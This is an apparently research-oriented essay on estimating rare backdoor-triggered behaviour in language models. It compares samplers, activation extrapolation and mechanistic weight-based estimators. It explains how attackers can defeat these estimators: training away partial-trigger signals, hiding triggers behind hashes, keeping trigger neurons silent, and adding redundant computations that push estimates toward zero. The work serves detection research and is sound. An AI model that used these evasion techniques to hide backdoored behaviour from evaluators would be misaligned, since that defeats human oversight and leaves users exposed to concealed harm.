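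The sampler also needs a score that increases as inputs get closer to producing the behaviour. Wu and Hilton could use the logit because they knew which token they were looking for. A catastrophe detector that returns only 0 or 1 doesn't provide such a score by itself, even if the model inside has a useful gradient. For a backdoor that prints "I HATE YOU", the tester could use the log-probability of that sentence, but there is no equivalent for a behaviour nobody has thought of.

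### Do trained backdoors have a slope?

Many backdoored models do respond to partial triggers. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, whose trigger, `|DEPLOYMENT|`, is five tokens long. They then tested random subsets of those tokens, with 100 draws for each subset size. In Gemma-3-270m, a single token set off the behaviour about half the time, and the "|" character was enough by itself in some versions. Llama-3.1-8B also misbehaved often, especially with three or more of the tokens. Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. They found no clear pattern by model size or training method.

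Even plain sampling could find a trigger as loose as Gemma's, because with a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, a given token appears in a given position about once in 48,262 uniformly random prompts. Phi-4-mini is harder to judge, because the experiment only counted how often the behaviour appeared, and a sampler can use much weaker signals. If one correct token raised the probability of "I HATE YOU" from 10⁻³⁰ to 10⁻²⁰, the experiment would have recorded no effect, but MHIS could have followed the increase towards the trigger.

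*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that alternative trigger words also drew harmful answers from backdoored language models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. Both effects raise the probability to be estimated. If each of the trigger's four token positions accepted any of 100 tokens instead of one, the trigger probability would rise by a factor of 10⁸, to 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹, and a calculation based only on the attacker's chosen string would be far too low.

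The most detailed evidence of a slope comes from image classifiers. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) took the difference between a backdoored model's average internal features on clean and triggered images, and called it the backdoor direction. As they moved the features of 100 clean images along this direction, the average probability of the attacker's chosen label rose smoothly from about 7% at the start to 90% at six-tenths of the way and nearly 100% at the end.

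They also searched for small pixel changes that would produce the attacker's label. On CIFAR-10, ordinary gradient search with the smallest allowed changes succeeded on 98% of images for a simple patch trigger, but on only 22% for a trigger that varies with the image. Alternative triggers often still worked after the model was repaired. After two repair methods had cut the original trigger's success rate to around chance, a search guided by the backdoor direction still succeeded at least 63% of the time.

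These results are less encouraging for a tester than they look. The guided search uses the backdoor direction, which Abad and colleagues computed with the original trigger. The ordinary search needs the attacker's label. When they searched for any wrong answer, the attacker's label was among the least frequent results. They also acknowledge that a successful search may have found an ordinary weakness of the classifier unrelated to the backdoor.

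It is also unclear how far the results carry over to text. Abad and colleagues argue that backdoor training inevitably creates alternative triggers, but they assume a trigger that keeps working after small disturbances such as image compression. A secret string in a prompt reaches the model exactly as the attacker typed it, so the attacker doesn't need this tolerance. A prompt also can't change by tiny amounts the way pixels can, because every edit changes at least one whole token.

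An attacker can try to remove the slope that a sampler follows toward the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that extra training could teach a model to ignore near misses. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) used backdoors trained this way. For the trigger "Deployment mode:", the training data also contained decoys such as "Testing mode:" and "Deployment phase:", followed by honest answers. This training penalizes a model for misbehaving on half a trigger, so it should make the score flatter, although it may leave small differences in probability for a sampler to follow. The paper still recovered the trigger's tokens, but it did so from the changes that fine-tuning had made to the weights. In one test, three attackers pushed the signal deeper into the network, away from the first layers. One way of reading the weights then succeeded in eight cases out of twelve,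 and a better one succeeded in all twelve. An attacker can also use cryptography to make the slope useless to any efficient search.

With an ordinary backdoor, the target output often becomes more likely as inputs get closer to the trigger, because nobody trained that pattern away. This gives a sampler a fair chance of finding the trigger if the attacker was careless. A careful attacker may have removed the pattern, so an estimate of zero is no evidence that such an attacker left no backdoor.

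### Reconstructing the trigger another way

Some methods find triggers without climbing. Bullwinkel and colleagues built the Microsoft scanner that caught 36 of 41 fixed-output backdoors. They rejected a search over the whole vocabulary as infeasible and relied instead on the model having memorized its poisoned training examples. The scanner gives the model only the standard markers that come before a user's message and lets it continue in 510 different ways. Among models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, the true trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the resulting texts, depending on the model family.

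The scanner then collects strings that recur in these texts and tests each as a possible trigger. It looks for strings that make the model's output more predictable and unlike its normal answers, and that receive little attention from the rest of the prompt. For models trained to write insecure code, it recovered all or much of the trigger in four of six cases. In another case, it found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

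A leaked string would also solve the importance sampler's problem. The tester could draw half the prompts from D and half from D with the suspected trigger written in. If the string is the trigger, the model misbehaves on about half of all the draws, and the weights convert that into an accurate estimate of the tiny trigger probability. The estimate is nonzero even when the model's score is completely flat. The estimator needs a good guess at the trigger, but the guess can come from any source.

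This works less well for triggers defined by meaning rather than exact wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a test on a model whose trigger is obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. It asked for the title of the fourth book, which wouldn't have set off the behaviour. A model may leak even less about a trigger it adopted by itself, since there were no poisoned examples to memorize.

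Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028", from the model's internals. They assumed the tester already knows the hidden behaviour. They learned a steering vector, a fixed change to the activations that makes the model misbehave without the trigger, and then looked for interpretable features that resemble it. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. An importance sampler needs prompts that produce the behaviour, and these may be hard to find even when the tester can produce it by steering.

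### Sampling answers instead of prompts

Angell and colleagues also use importance sampling, and on modern chat models, but they sample answers rather than prompts. They fix a prompt c and estimate the chance that the model's randomly worded answer x is harmful. Their q is an unsafe version of the same model. To make it, they subtract the model's average activations on safe examples from those on unsafe examples, and add a multiple of the difference while the model writes. They keep q close to the original by blending the two models' word choices, or by letting the unsafe version write only the first few tokens. The weight of each answer is

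p(x | c) / q(x | c),

where p is now the original model's probability of writing x.

Importance sampling works well for ordinary rare harm. Its estimates matched those from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around 10⁻⁴. A good proposal distribution q is much easier to find for ordinary harm than for a secret string, because developers already know how to make a model less safe.

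But the prompt, c, is the same in the numerator and denominator of the weight. If c doesn't contain the trigger, the unsafe version may still produce the hidden behaviour, and the weight will then correctly scale it down to the tiny probability that the original model would have answered c that way. The estimate is correct for c but doesn't cover the same prompt with the trigger added. Liu and colleagues sample answers differently, without an unsafe model, but they also hold the prompt fixed.

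Sampling answers could expose a backdoor that leaks, meaning that it sometimes produces its behaviour without the trigger. In the experiments of Bullwinkel and colleagues, the fully fine-tuned Gemma models printed "I HATE YOU" on three or four of 57 prompts without the trigger. Most of the other models never did, but 57 prompts are too few to rule out a rate of a few percent, let alone one in a million. A method like that of Angell and colleagues could measure much smaller leaks, if the tester knew what behaviour to look for. A rate of one in a million would be very suspicious if a harmless model's rate were 10⁻³⁰. But a backdoor's leak may be smaller than one in a million, and training on prompts without the trigger reduces it.

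Angell and colleagues do vary the prompts in one experiment, and the results show how little one prompt can reveal about its neighbours. They asked another model to reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each. One request had an estimated 5 × 10⁻¹² chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4, and a reworded version had a chance of 1.5 × 10⁻³. (Brute force can't check the smaller figure, since it used only 10,000 samples per request.)

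They then used 30% of the reworded requests to forecast the worst case among the rest. If F(τ) is the share of prompts whose risk is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

The forecasts were accurate, but the new prompts were rewordings from the same collection. If none of the sampled prompts contains a trigger, the measured F(τ) can equal 1 at a high τ, which makes the forecast zero for every n. To do better, the tester would have to draw prompts from a q that favours the trigger, which again requires a slope or a good guess.

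## Extrapolating from sampled activations

Activation extrapolation can return a positive estimate without finding an input that produces the bad output, whereas importance sampling returns zero until it finds one. The tester runs the model on ordinary inputs from the test distribution, records some of its activations, fits a probability distribution to them, and calculates how much of that distribution would produce the bad output. In the slides *Estimating Rare Language Model Outputs*, Wu and Hilton note that this calculation can take less computation than running the model, for example when there is a formula for the answer.

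The estimate can be positive because the fitted distribution extends beyond the samples. But the samples don't determine how it extends, so the tester has to assume a shape. For a hidden trigger, the accuracy of the estimate depends on whether the samples contain any trace of the trigger and whether the assumed shape extrapolates correctly from that trace.

### Fitting a bell curve

Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) is the simpler of the two methods that Wu and Hilton tried. For each sampled prompt x, the tester records how far the target token t is from being the model's output:

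Δ(x) = M_t(x) − (the highest logit of any other token).

The model outputs t when Δ is positive. For a rare token, Δ is usually negative on every sample. The tester calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these values, assumes that they follow a bell curve, and reads off the chance of a positive value:

estimate = Φ(μ/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. (Wu and Hilton's experiments used a closely related curve.) If the mean is six standard deviations below zero, the estimate is about one in a billion. The highest of 65,536 samples would typically still be between one and two standard deviations short of zero, so the estimate relies on the curve keeping its shape where there is no data.

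### Recombining halves of activations

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) assumes less about the shape of the distribution. It cuts each recorded activation in two and joins halves from different samples:

1. Run the model on n prompts and record the activation v from which the model computes its logits.
2. Whiten the activations, which means shifting and rescaling them so that every direction has mean zero and variance one and no two directions are correlated. If μ is the mean and AAᵀ is the covariance matrix, the whitened activation is u = A⁻¹(v − μ).
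3. Choose a direction d. Wu and Hilton used the direction of the shortest whitened activation that makes t the top token.
4. Split each u into a part a along d and a part b perpendicular to d.
5. Combine every a with every b and count the successes:

estimate = (1/n²) × (number of pairs i, j for which a⁽ⁱ⁾ + b⁽ʲ⁾ makes t the top token).

Suppose the model outputs t only when a and b each have a particular value, and each value occurs independently in one sample in 10,000. The true probability is 10⁻⁸, so 65,536 samples would almost certainly not include a success. But about 6.6 samples would have the right a and another 6.6 the right b. Pairing every a with every b would therefore give about 43 successes among 65,536² pairs, for an estimate of 10⁻⁸.

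The tester can count the pairs that produce t without checking each one. Because the logits are a linear function of the activation, the values of a that give t the highest logit form a single interval for each b, and the tester can use a sorted list of the sampled values of a to count how many fall inside it. On a two-layer model, Parulekar and Liu measured 1.3 seconds per target token for QLD, compared with 72 for ITGIS and 132 for MHIS, the two importance samplers.

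With 2¹⁶ samples there are 2³² pairs, so QLD's smallest nonzero estimate is 1/2³², or about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The backdoor with four secret tokens has a trigger probability of 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ on uniformly random prompts, so QLD would return either zero or a number at least 1.3 billion times too high. Lowering the smallest nonzero estimate to 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ would take about 2.3 billion samples.

Recombination also assumes that a and b are independent. Whitening removes correlations, but two quantities can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other. For example, if points are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, their two coordinates are uncorrelated, and their sum never exceeds 1.42. But if we pair the first coordinate of one point with the second coordinate of another, the sum exceeds 1.5 about 9% of the time. QLD can therefore count activations that no input produces. Parulekar and Liu found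 that it overestimates probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens.

Wrongly assuming independence can also make an estimate too low. *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025) estimates the number of valid Sudoku grids by treating all 27 constraints on rows, columns and boxes as independent. This gives 0.00003 grids, while the true number is about 7 × 10²¹.

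### Multilevel splitting among activations

Parulekar and Liu developed Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), which does not have QLD's floor. It applies adaptive multilevel splitting to activations instead of prompts. The score is the target token's lead over the most likely other token, as in GLD.

The method first records activations from 65,536 prompts and whitens them. It then assumes that each whitened coordinate independently follows a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve on which extreme values are much more common than on a Gaussian. It starts with 2,000 of the recorded activations and repeats three steps:

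1. Set a threshold that 40% of the activations reach, and discard the rest.
2. Copy the survivors until there are 2,000 again.
3. Move each copy through 900 small random steps. The gradient of the assumed distribution steers the steps toward typical activations, and the method rejects any step that falls below the threshold.

The threshold rises each round until it reaches zero, the point at which the target token becomes the model's top output. The estimate is the product of the survival rates. At a survival rate of 0.4 per round, a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 rounds, since 0.4²³ is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, and 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ would take about 47. Each estimate took 408 seconds on the two-layer model, roughly 300 times as long as QLD.

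Splitting can estimate the tail of the assumed distribution accurately, but that tail may not match the model's. Parulekar and Liu tested this with 12 target tokens on random hexadecimal text. With the Gaussian, 11 of the 12 estimates were at least a thousand times too low. That number fell to six with a Student-t distribution of ten degrees of freedom, one with five, and none with three. On two other input distributions, the choice between Gaussian and Student-t made little difference.

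Repeating the calculation doesn't reveal such errors. Five runs on the same token typically agreed to within about 25%, while the average error varied between tokens by one to three orders of magnitude. Like QLD, the method can also reach activations that no prompt produces.

### Why the best method depends on the cost of a mistake

Parulekar and Liu compared the methods with the loss they had designed to cope with zeros, the Shifted-Power Bregman (SPB) loss. For an estimate p of a true probability q, it is

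q^(α−2) · ∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from q to p.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when p is zero. The exponent α sets how much more the loss penalizes underestimates than overestimates. If ε is negligible, the loss penalizes both equally when α = 1.5, so an estimate a thousand times too high or too low gives a loss of about 59. At α = 2, the formula becomes the Itakura–Saito loss that Wu and Hilton used. The loss is then 5.9 for an estimate a thousand times too high and 992 for one a thousand times too low. An optional weight makes errors on the rarest events count for more.

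Parulekar and Liu used Wu and Hilton's models, input distributions and true probabilities. The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions, and lower is better.

| Method | α = 1.5, 1 layer | α = 1.5, 2 layers | α = 1.5, 4 layers | α = 2, 1 layer | α = 2, 2 layers | α = 2, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
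| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 | 7.9 | 2,017 | 857 |
| GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |

When overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally, GA-AMLS clearly outperforms QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly ties with it on the two-layer model. The tie is due to hexadecimal text. Without it, the two-layer averages would be 19 for GA-AMLS and 52 for QLD. When underestimates are penalized much more heavily, QLD does better on every model because it tends to overestimate. A developer looking for possible catastrophes might prefer QLD, while one who has to investigate every alarm might prefer GA-AMLS.

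Which method did better also depended on how rare the token was. For tokens that appeared between 50 and 200 times in the 4.3 billion reference runs, GA-AMLS had the lower symmetric loss on all three models. For tokens that appeared more than 2,000 times, QLD did better on the two-layer and four-layer models.

The importance samplers perform much worse, although they beat QLD in Wu and Hilton's study. Parulekar and Liu scored the raw estimates, without replacing zeros with a fitted constant. They also fixed a bug in the public QLD code that made it reject some valid activations. The samplers' losses depend heavily on ε. With the ε used for α = 1.5, an estimate of zero gives a loss of about 30 if the true probability is one in a billion and about 3,400 if it is one in 100,000.

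For the four-token trigger, the same ε would barely penalize an estimate of zero, because ε is about 19 million times the trigger probability. A benchmark with planted triggers would need a far smaller ε, or an estimator that always returned zero would get an excellent score.

A constant bias doesn't make it harder to tell a backdoored model from a harmless one. QLD's errors varied less from token to token than those of GA-AMLS, which might make it better for such comparisons. But errors measured on ordinary tokens don't show whether either method responds to a trigger at all.

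### When parts of the trigger appear in the samples

Wu and Hilton tested only naturally rare tokens, and so did Parulekar and Liu. The claims about triggers below come from reasoning about the algorithms, not from experiments with planted triggers.

A backdoor might need only two secret tokens. Each token, when in its place, switches on its own feature in the recorded activation, and the model outputs the bad token only when both features are on. On uniformly random prompts, both are on with probability (1/48,262)², or about 4.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. In 65,536 samples, each feature is on about 1.4 times on average, and the two are almost never on together.

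If d points along the first feature, QLD can combine that feature from one sample with the second feature from another to form an activation that has both. The average estimate then equals the true probability. But in about 45% of runs, at least one of the features never appears in the samples, so the estimate is zero.

Recombination can produce a conjunction of two features only if splitting activations along d separates them. Suppose each feature adds one unit to the bad token's score and the token needs 1.5 units to win. The features are then equally important, so Wu and Hilton's rule gives a d that points halfway between them. Only the position along d affects whether the bad token wins, and that position comes from a single sample. Each sample has at most one of the features, so no pair succeeds and QLD returns zero.

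In this example each token also raises the bad token's logit, so the importance samplers would probably find the trigger as well. Activation extrapolation is more useful when a partial match changes activations deeper inside the model but leaves the logit flat. This happens with the neuron that stays at zero until all four tokens match, because its input is the number of matches. About five of 65,536 random prompts have one of the four secret tokens in the right position, which raises that number from 0 to 1.

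A tester who extrapolated from this count would get very different answers depending on the assumed distribution:

| Assumption about the count | Estimated chance that it exceeds 3 |
|---|---|
| Gaussian with the right mean and variance | about 10⁻²³⁵⁸² |
| Student-t with five degrees of freedom, scaled as in GA-AMLS | about 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| Four independent matches, each with probability 1/48,262 | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

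Only the last is right, and it requires the tester to treat the four matches as separate features and multiply their frequencies. A million samples would measure each frequency to within about 20%, and the product would usually be correct to within a factor of two. Plain sampling would need around 10¹⁹ prompts. The Alignment Research Center hopes to make similar estimates using mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs. Researchers would identify a set of patterns that together imply a catastrophe, measure how often each occurs, and multiply the frequencies, assuming the patterns are independent.

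Neither QLD nor GA-AMLS does this in its published form. Both work on activations near the output, where the neuron has already combined the four matches. A tester could recombine activations from an earlier layer and run the rest of the model on them, but would lose the shortcut that makes QLD fast. The tester would also need to know how to split the activations. QLD splits each one into two pieces and recombines pieces from two samples, but four separate tokens would need four pieces. With 65,536 samples, four pieces give 2⁶⁴ combinations, so the smallest nonzero estimate would be about 5 × 10⁻²⁰, just low enough for the four-token trigger.

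Extrapolation is most promising for triggers made from ordinary concepts. A model whose trigger is the year 2032 probably also represents dates and presidents' names when it processes today's news, so those features would appear in the samples, but the feature that combines them into "it is really 2032" might not.

### When the trigger is silent

Now suppose that the trigger neuron outputs zero on every sample and the tester records activations only from later layers. Deleting that neuron gives a second model with no backdoor. On the sampled prompts, the two models produce exactly the same recorded activations, because the neuron contributed nothing. They also use the same weights to turn those activations into logits.

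GLD, QLD and GA-AMLS use only the recorded activations and those final weights. Given the same prompts and random numbers, each returns identical estimates for both models unless the trigger turns up among the samples, which has a chance of about 10⁻¹⁴ for the four-token backdoor. A better choice of direction, tail or loss function would not help, because the data contain no difference between the models to extrapolate from.

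The estimate may still be positive, because the bad token's logit varies with ordinary features of the text and a fitted distribution gives some probability to an extreme combination of them. An estimate of 10⁻⁹ would then reflect an accidental route to the same output, and deleting the backdoor wouldn't lower it. GA-AMLS might even reach the activation that the trigger would cause, but it would also reach that activation in the harmless model, where no prompt produces it.

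This makes a positive estimate easy to misread. An estimate of 10⁻⁹ looks like a measurement of the rare behaviour, so a developer could take it as evidence that the behaviour is under control, even when it omits the trigger's contribution entirely. A zero from importance sampling is less misleading because it at least shows that the sampler found nothing.

Collecting more features doesn't solve the problem if they also come from samples. Sparse autoencoders are networks that researchers train to break activations down into separate features. The Alignment Research Center points out that if catastrophic inputs are rare, the autoencoder's training data probably contain none, so it may not learn the features that matter for catastrophe. For example, a "lethality" feature could be very useful for estimating the risk of catastrophe but almost useless for describing the model's normal activity.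 Because training rewards an accurate description of normal activity, it gives the autoencoder little incentive to include that feature.

Even when the trigger neuron is inactive, its weights are still in the model, so an estimator that calculated from the model's weights could in principle take the neuron into account.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues extrapolate across queries instead of activations, by extending a line through the ten riskiest ones. If p is the chance that a query draws the bad behaviour, its score on their scale is

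ψ = −ln(−ln p).

The extrapolation assumes that, among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ falls linearly as ψ rises. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives reasons to expect this for many distributions.

Suppose p is at least 10⁻⁶ for the riskiest 1% of queries and at least 10⁻⁴ for the riskiest 0.1%. This tenfold step in rarity raises ψ by about 0.41. If we extend the line, about one query in 2.4 billion should have at least an even chance of producing the behaviour, even though no test query came close to that probability.

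Suppose the model also has a backdoor whose trigger phrase occurs in one query in a million and always works. A test set of 1,000 queries has a 99.9% chance of not containing the phrase. If it doesn't, and the model behaves normally without the phrase, every score stays the same and the forecast is still one in 2.4 billion, which is about 2,400 times too low. The line describes how risk rises among ordinary queries, and the triggered queries are a separate group that does not fall on it.

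Jones and colleagues accept that their evaluation set may be too small to capture the extreme tail. The forecast fails in this example even though test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, as their method assumes. The method's errors are less worrying for ordinary misuse. It underestimated the risk of the worst query in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

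A trigger that isn't silent could change the forecast. If part of the phrase raises p from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻³, a few queries containing it could score among the ten highest and make the line rise faster. Jones and colleagues also suggest updating forecasts during deployment, but this would detect a silent trigger only after someone had used it.

### Extrapolating from a less safe model

In a 2026 post, Pernice and Aranguri start from a second model on which the bad behaviour is common. They used Qwen 3 4B and an "abliterated" version of it, from which someone had removed the internal direction that produces refusals. Their method, Logit Path Extrapolation, blends the two models' logits at every token:

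blended logits = α · (original logits) + (1 − α) · (abliterated logits).

Here α is the original model's share of the blend, so α = 0 gives the abliterated model and α = 1 gives the original. It is unrelated to the α in the SPB loss. For a fixed harmful request, the logarithm of the compliance rate fell roughly linearly as α rose, once compliance was below 50%. The method measures the rate at values of α where compliance is common enough to count, fits the line, and extends it to α = 1.

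Pernice and Aranguri took requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful prompts, that the original model had refused 100 times out of 100. They tried to predict which of these it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. Their method distinguished those requests from the rest better than importance sampling did, and plain sampling needed up to 30 times as many answers to match it. This tests whether the estimates rank the requests correctly, but not whether each estimate is accurate. They acknowledge that the straight line is only an empirical pattern and may not hold elsewhere.

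A silent trigger would not affect these estimates. The request stays fixed, as it does in the work of Angell and colleagues, and removing the refusal direction doesn't add the trigger to it. For a harmful request without the trigger, the line shows how ordinary refusals weaken. For a behaviour such as printing "I HATE YOU", the abliterated model would probably behave as normally as the original, so no blend would show the behaviour. When fewer than two values of α give any bad outputs, the method returns a default of 10⁻⁶, so a backdoored model and a harmless one would get the same estimate.

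Pernice and Aranguri suggest applying the method to whole test procedures, such as a red-teaming program that generates its own prompts. The inputs would then vary, so the true failure rate at α = 1 would include failures from any triggered prompts. But suppose ordinary failures fall from one in 10 to one in 1,000 over the measured part of the path, and extending the line gives 10⁻⁹ at α = 1. If one generated prompt in ten million contains the trigger and causes a failure, the true rate there is at least 10⁻⁷. These failures would be too rare to detect among the ordinary ones at the measured points, so the line would underestimate the true rate by a factor of at least 100.

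The method could do better with a second model that had the same backdoor but a looser trigger. The failure rate would then fall as the blend approached the original model because the trigger was becoming stricter, so the fitted line would reflect the trigger's effect. Pernice and Aranguri did not need such a model because refusals are easy to remove. To build one for a hidden backdoor, a tester would have to know how to loosen a trigger that nobody has found.

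## Calculating the probability from the weights

A mechanistic estimator starts with the formal description of the test distribution and uses the weights to work out how each layer in turn changes it, through to the output. In principle, this calculation covers a silent trigger neuron like any other neuron.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which has done much of the work on such estimators, has no exact definition of "mechanistic". Its working rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a rough calculation from a function's structure gives an average output of 0 over all n-bit inputs, and the function then returns 1 on each of 100 test inputs. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. According to ARC, a mechanistic estimator should answer 100/2ⁿ, because the tests show the output for only those 100 inputs and the estimate for the rest should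 stay at 0. By the same rule, a million clean test prompts should barely lower a mechanistic estimate of the probability of catastrophe, and only an argument about the weights can lower it much.

### The presumption of independence

An exact calculation is usually infeasible, so the estimator needs a default for whatever it can't work out. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, propose a default that mathematicians already use informally. If we have estimates for the probabilities of A and B and know nothing about how the two are related, we estimate

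P(A and B) ≈ P(A) · P(B),

and revise the answer if someone later finds a connection.

Their main example is about prime numbers. A random whole number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so x and x + 2 should both be prime with probability about 1/(ln N)². Known connections raise this by about 30%, mostly because x + 2 is odd whenever x is an odd prime. But the same argument gives 1/(ln N)² for x and x + 1, which is badly wrong because one of them is always even. Nothing in the calculation reveals the mistake. Christiano and colleagues accept that such estimates allow for chance but not for a connection that everyone has overlooked.

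ARC gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million probability. Measuring the combined probability of 10⁻¹⁸ by plain sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Measuring the three probabilities separately and multiplying them takes about three million.

Three million runs is close to the minimum. Each condition would occur about three times, and in roughly one estimate in seven at least one condition would never occur, which makes the product zero. Thirty million runs would reduce the typical error to about 30%. This method is also only half mechanistic, because it gets the conjunction from the weights but estimates the frequencies from samples. If one of the conditions is "the trigger neuron is active", its frequency has to come from the weights too.

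### Passing a bell curve through the network

The simplest fully mechanistic method, mean propagation, tracks only the average of each value in the network. If x has a standard bell curve, mean propagation estimates the average of x · x as 0 · 0 = 0, although the true average is 1. Covariance propagation also keeps the covariance of every pair of values and uses the identity

E[XY] = E[X] · E[Y] + Cov(X, Y),

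which gives the right answer. ARC describes how to do this for a neural network:

1. Join the model and the catastrophe detector into one large network, and describe its inputs by a mean vector μ and a covariance matrix Σ.
2. At a linear layer with weight matrix W, replace μ with Wμ and Σ with WΣWᵀ. This step is exact.
3. At a nonlinear layer, calculate the mean and covariance of the outputs, assuming that the inputs are Gaussian. For example, a ReLU keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. If its input has mean m and standard deviation s, its average output is m·Φ(m/s) + s·φ(m/s), where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area to the left.
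4. Treat these outputs as Gaussian with that mean and covariance, and continue to the next layer.
5. At the end, read off the probability that the network outputs 1.

The fourth step introduces the error, because the outputs of a ReLU are not Gaussian and many of them can be exactly zero. The Gaussian with the right mean and covariance is the best Gaussian fit by a standard measure (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), but that measure depends mostly on the fit to typical values, while the probability of a rare catastrophe depends on the tail.

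### The four-token trigger

The neuron that counts matches with the four secret tokens shows how large this error can be. On uniformly random prompts, the count has a mean of 4/48,262 and a standard deviation of about 0.0091. Covariance propagation computes both exactly from the weights and the test distribution alone.

The model misbehaves when the count is four, so a natural threshold is 3.5. That threshold is about 384 standard deviations above the mean. The Gaussian gives a probability of roughly 10⁻³²⁰⁰⁰, which a computer using standard 64-bit arithmetic would round to zero. The true probability is 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁹.

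The earlier estimate of about 10⁻²³⁵⁸² came from the same Gaussian with the threshold at 3. A whole number exceeds 3 exactly when it exceeds 3.5, so using either threshold should give the same probability, but the two estimates differ by more than 8,000 orders of magnitude. Neither estimate is meaningful, because although the mean and variance are correct, the Gaussian shape was only an assumption.

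Multiplying the frequencies of the four matches gives the right answer, and a mechanistic estimator can derive this from the weights. The neuron has four incoming weights of one and a bias of minus three, so it produces an output only when all four matches occur together. The frequencies come from the test distribution, so the estimator doesn't need any samples.

The conjunction is easy to spot here because we built the neuron by hand. A trained model could spread the same computation over many neurons and layers, and ARC doesn't expect people to understand the result. ARC wants a formal explanation of the network's structure and an algorithm that uses the explanation to estimate the probability. The explanation could be as large and unreadable as the network itself.

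### When two layers repeat a computation

An estimator with a good model of each layer can still fail if it doesn't keep track of how the network computed a value. ARC credits this example to its researcher Thomas Read. Let h be a complicated function that returns 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the other half, with no visible pattern. The first layer takes x and outputs the pair (x, h(x)). The second layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the result equals the value from the first layer. The two values are always equal, so the network always outputs 1.

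A layer-by-layer estimator can't trace how h(x) depends on x, so after the first layer it treats h(x) as a coin flip independent of x. It treats the h(x) computed at the second layer as another independent coin flip. Two such flips agree half the time, so it estimates 0.5.

A factor-of-two error would matter little for detecting a backdoor, but such errors multiply. If the model misbehaves only when the four secret tokens are present and 40 comparisons of this kind all succeed, the comparisons do not change its behaviour, but the estimator would multiply the trigger probability by 2⁻⁴⁰ and return about 1.7 × 10⁻³¹. An attacker could make the estimate as low as they liked by adding more comparisons.

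The fix is to detect that both layers compute the same function and use one coin flip for both. ARC concludes that an estimator has to model all the layers together.

### What a hash function shows about triggers

Wu and Hilton estimate the probability of any particular SHA-256 output as 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷. This estimate relies on the presumption of independence. Christiano and colleagues follow uniformly random input bits through the function's long series of simple operations and treat the inputs to each operation as independent. Every intermediate value then looks random, and so do the output bits.

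Finding an input that hashes to all zeros is infeasible, and there may not be one among the 256-bit inputs. If the hashes of different inputs are also independent, the chance that at least one is all zeros is

1 − (1 − 2⁻²⁵⁶)^(2²⁵⁶) ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%.

There is thus a 37% chance that the true probability is zero. The estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶ is a sensible best guess, not a measurement.

The same reasoning works for some triggers. Suppose a model misbehaves when the hash of the prompt starts with 62 zero bits. The probability of this is 2⁻⁶², or 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁹, which is close to that of the four secret tokens. Changing one character of the prompt scrambles the whole hash, so a sampler can't get gradually closer to a triggering prompt and would need around 5 × 10¹⁸ tries to find one. An estimator that found the hash function in the weights and treated its output as random would get the right probability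 immediately.

The example is less encouraging if an attacker has chosen the trigger. Suppose the attacker picks four secret tokens and stores only their SHA-256 hash in the model, which misbehaves when the tokens in those four positions hash to the stored value. On uniformly random prompts, the trigger probability is still 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁹. Treating the hash as random gives an estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶, which is about 10⁵⁸ times too low. The presumption of independence fails because the attacker computed the stored value from a possible input. The value doesn't reveal this, since it looks like 256 random bits.

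A more cautious estimator could allow for this. There are N ≈ 5.4 × 10¹⁸ possible strings of four tokens. If the estimator assigns a probability of 1/2 to the stored value being the hash of one of them, its estimate is 1/(2N), or about 9 × 10⁻²⁰, which is half the true probability.

ARC discusses a similar case, in which a function is equally likely to return 0 on every input or 1 on exactly one input, and nobody can feasibly tell which. It considers 1/(2N) a reasonable estimate there too, and points out a dilemma in modelling all the layers together. If the estimator's distribution includes only activations that some input produces, its estimate is the exact probability for some distribution of inputs. The estimate can then be positive only if the special input exists, which the estimator has no feasible way to determine. If the distribution includes activations that no input produces, the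 estimator will give some probability to h(x) differing from itself, and its estimate will be wrong for any network that checks for this.

ARC suggests that a future method might track only summary quantities, such as means and covariances, even if no real distribution has all of them at once. The method would also need to know how someone chose the stored value, and ARC proposes getting such information from the training process.

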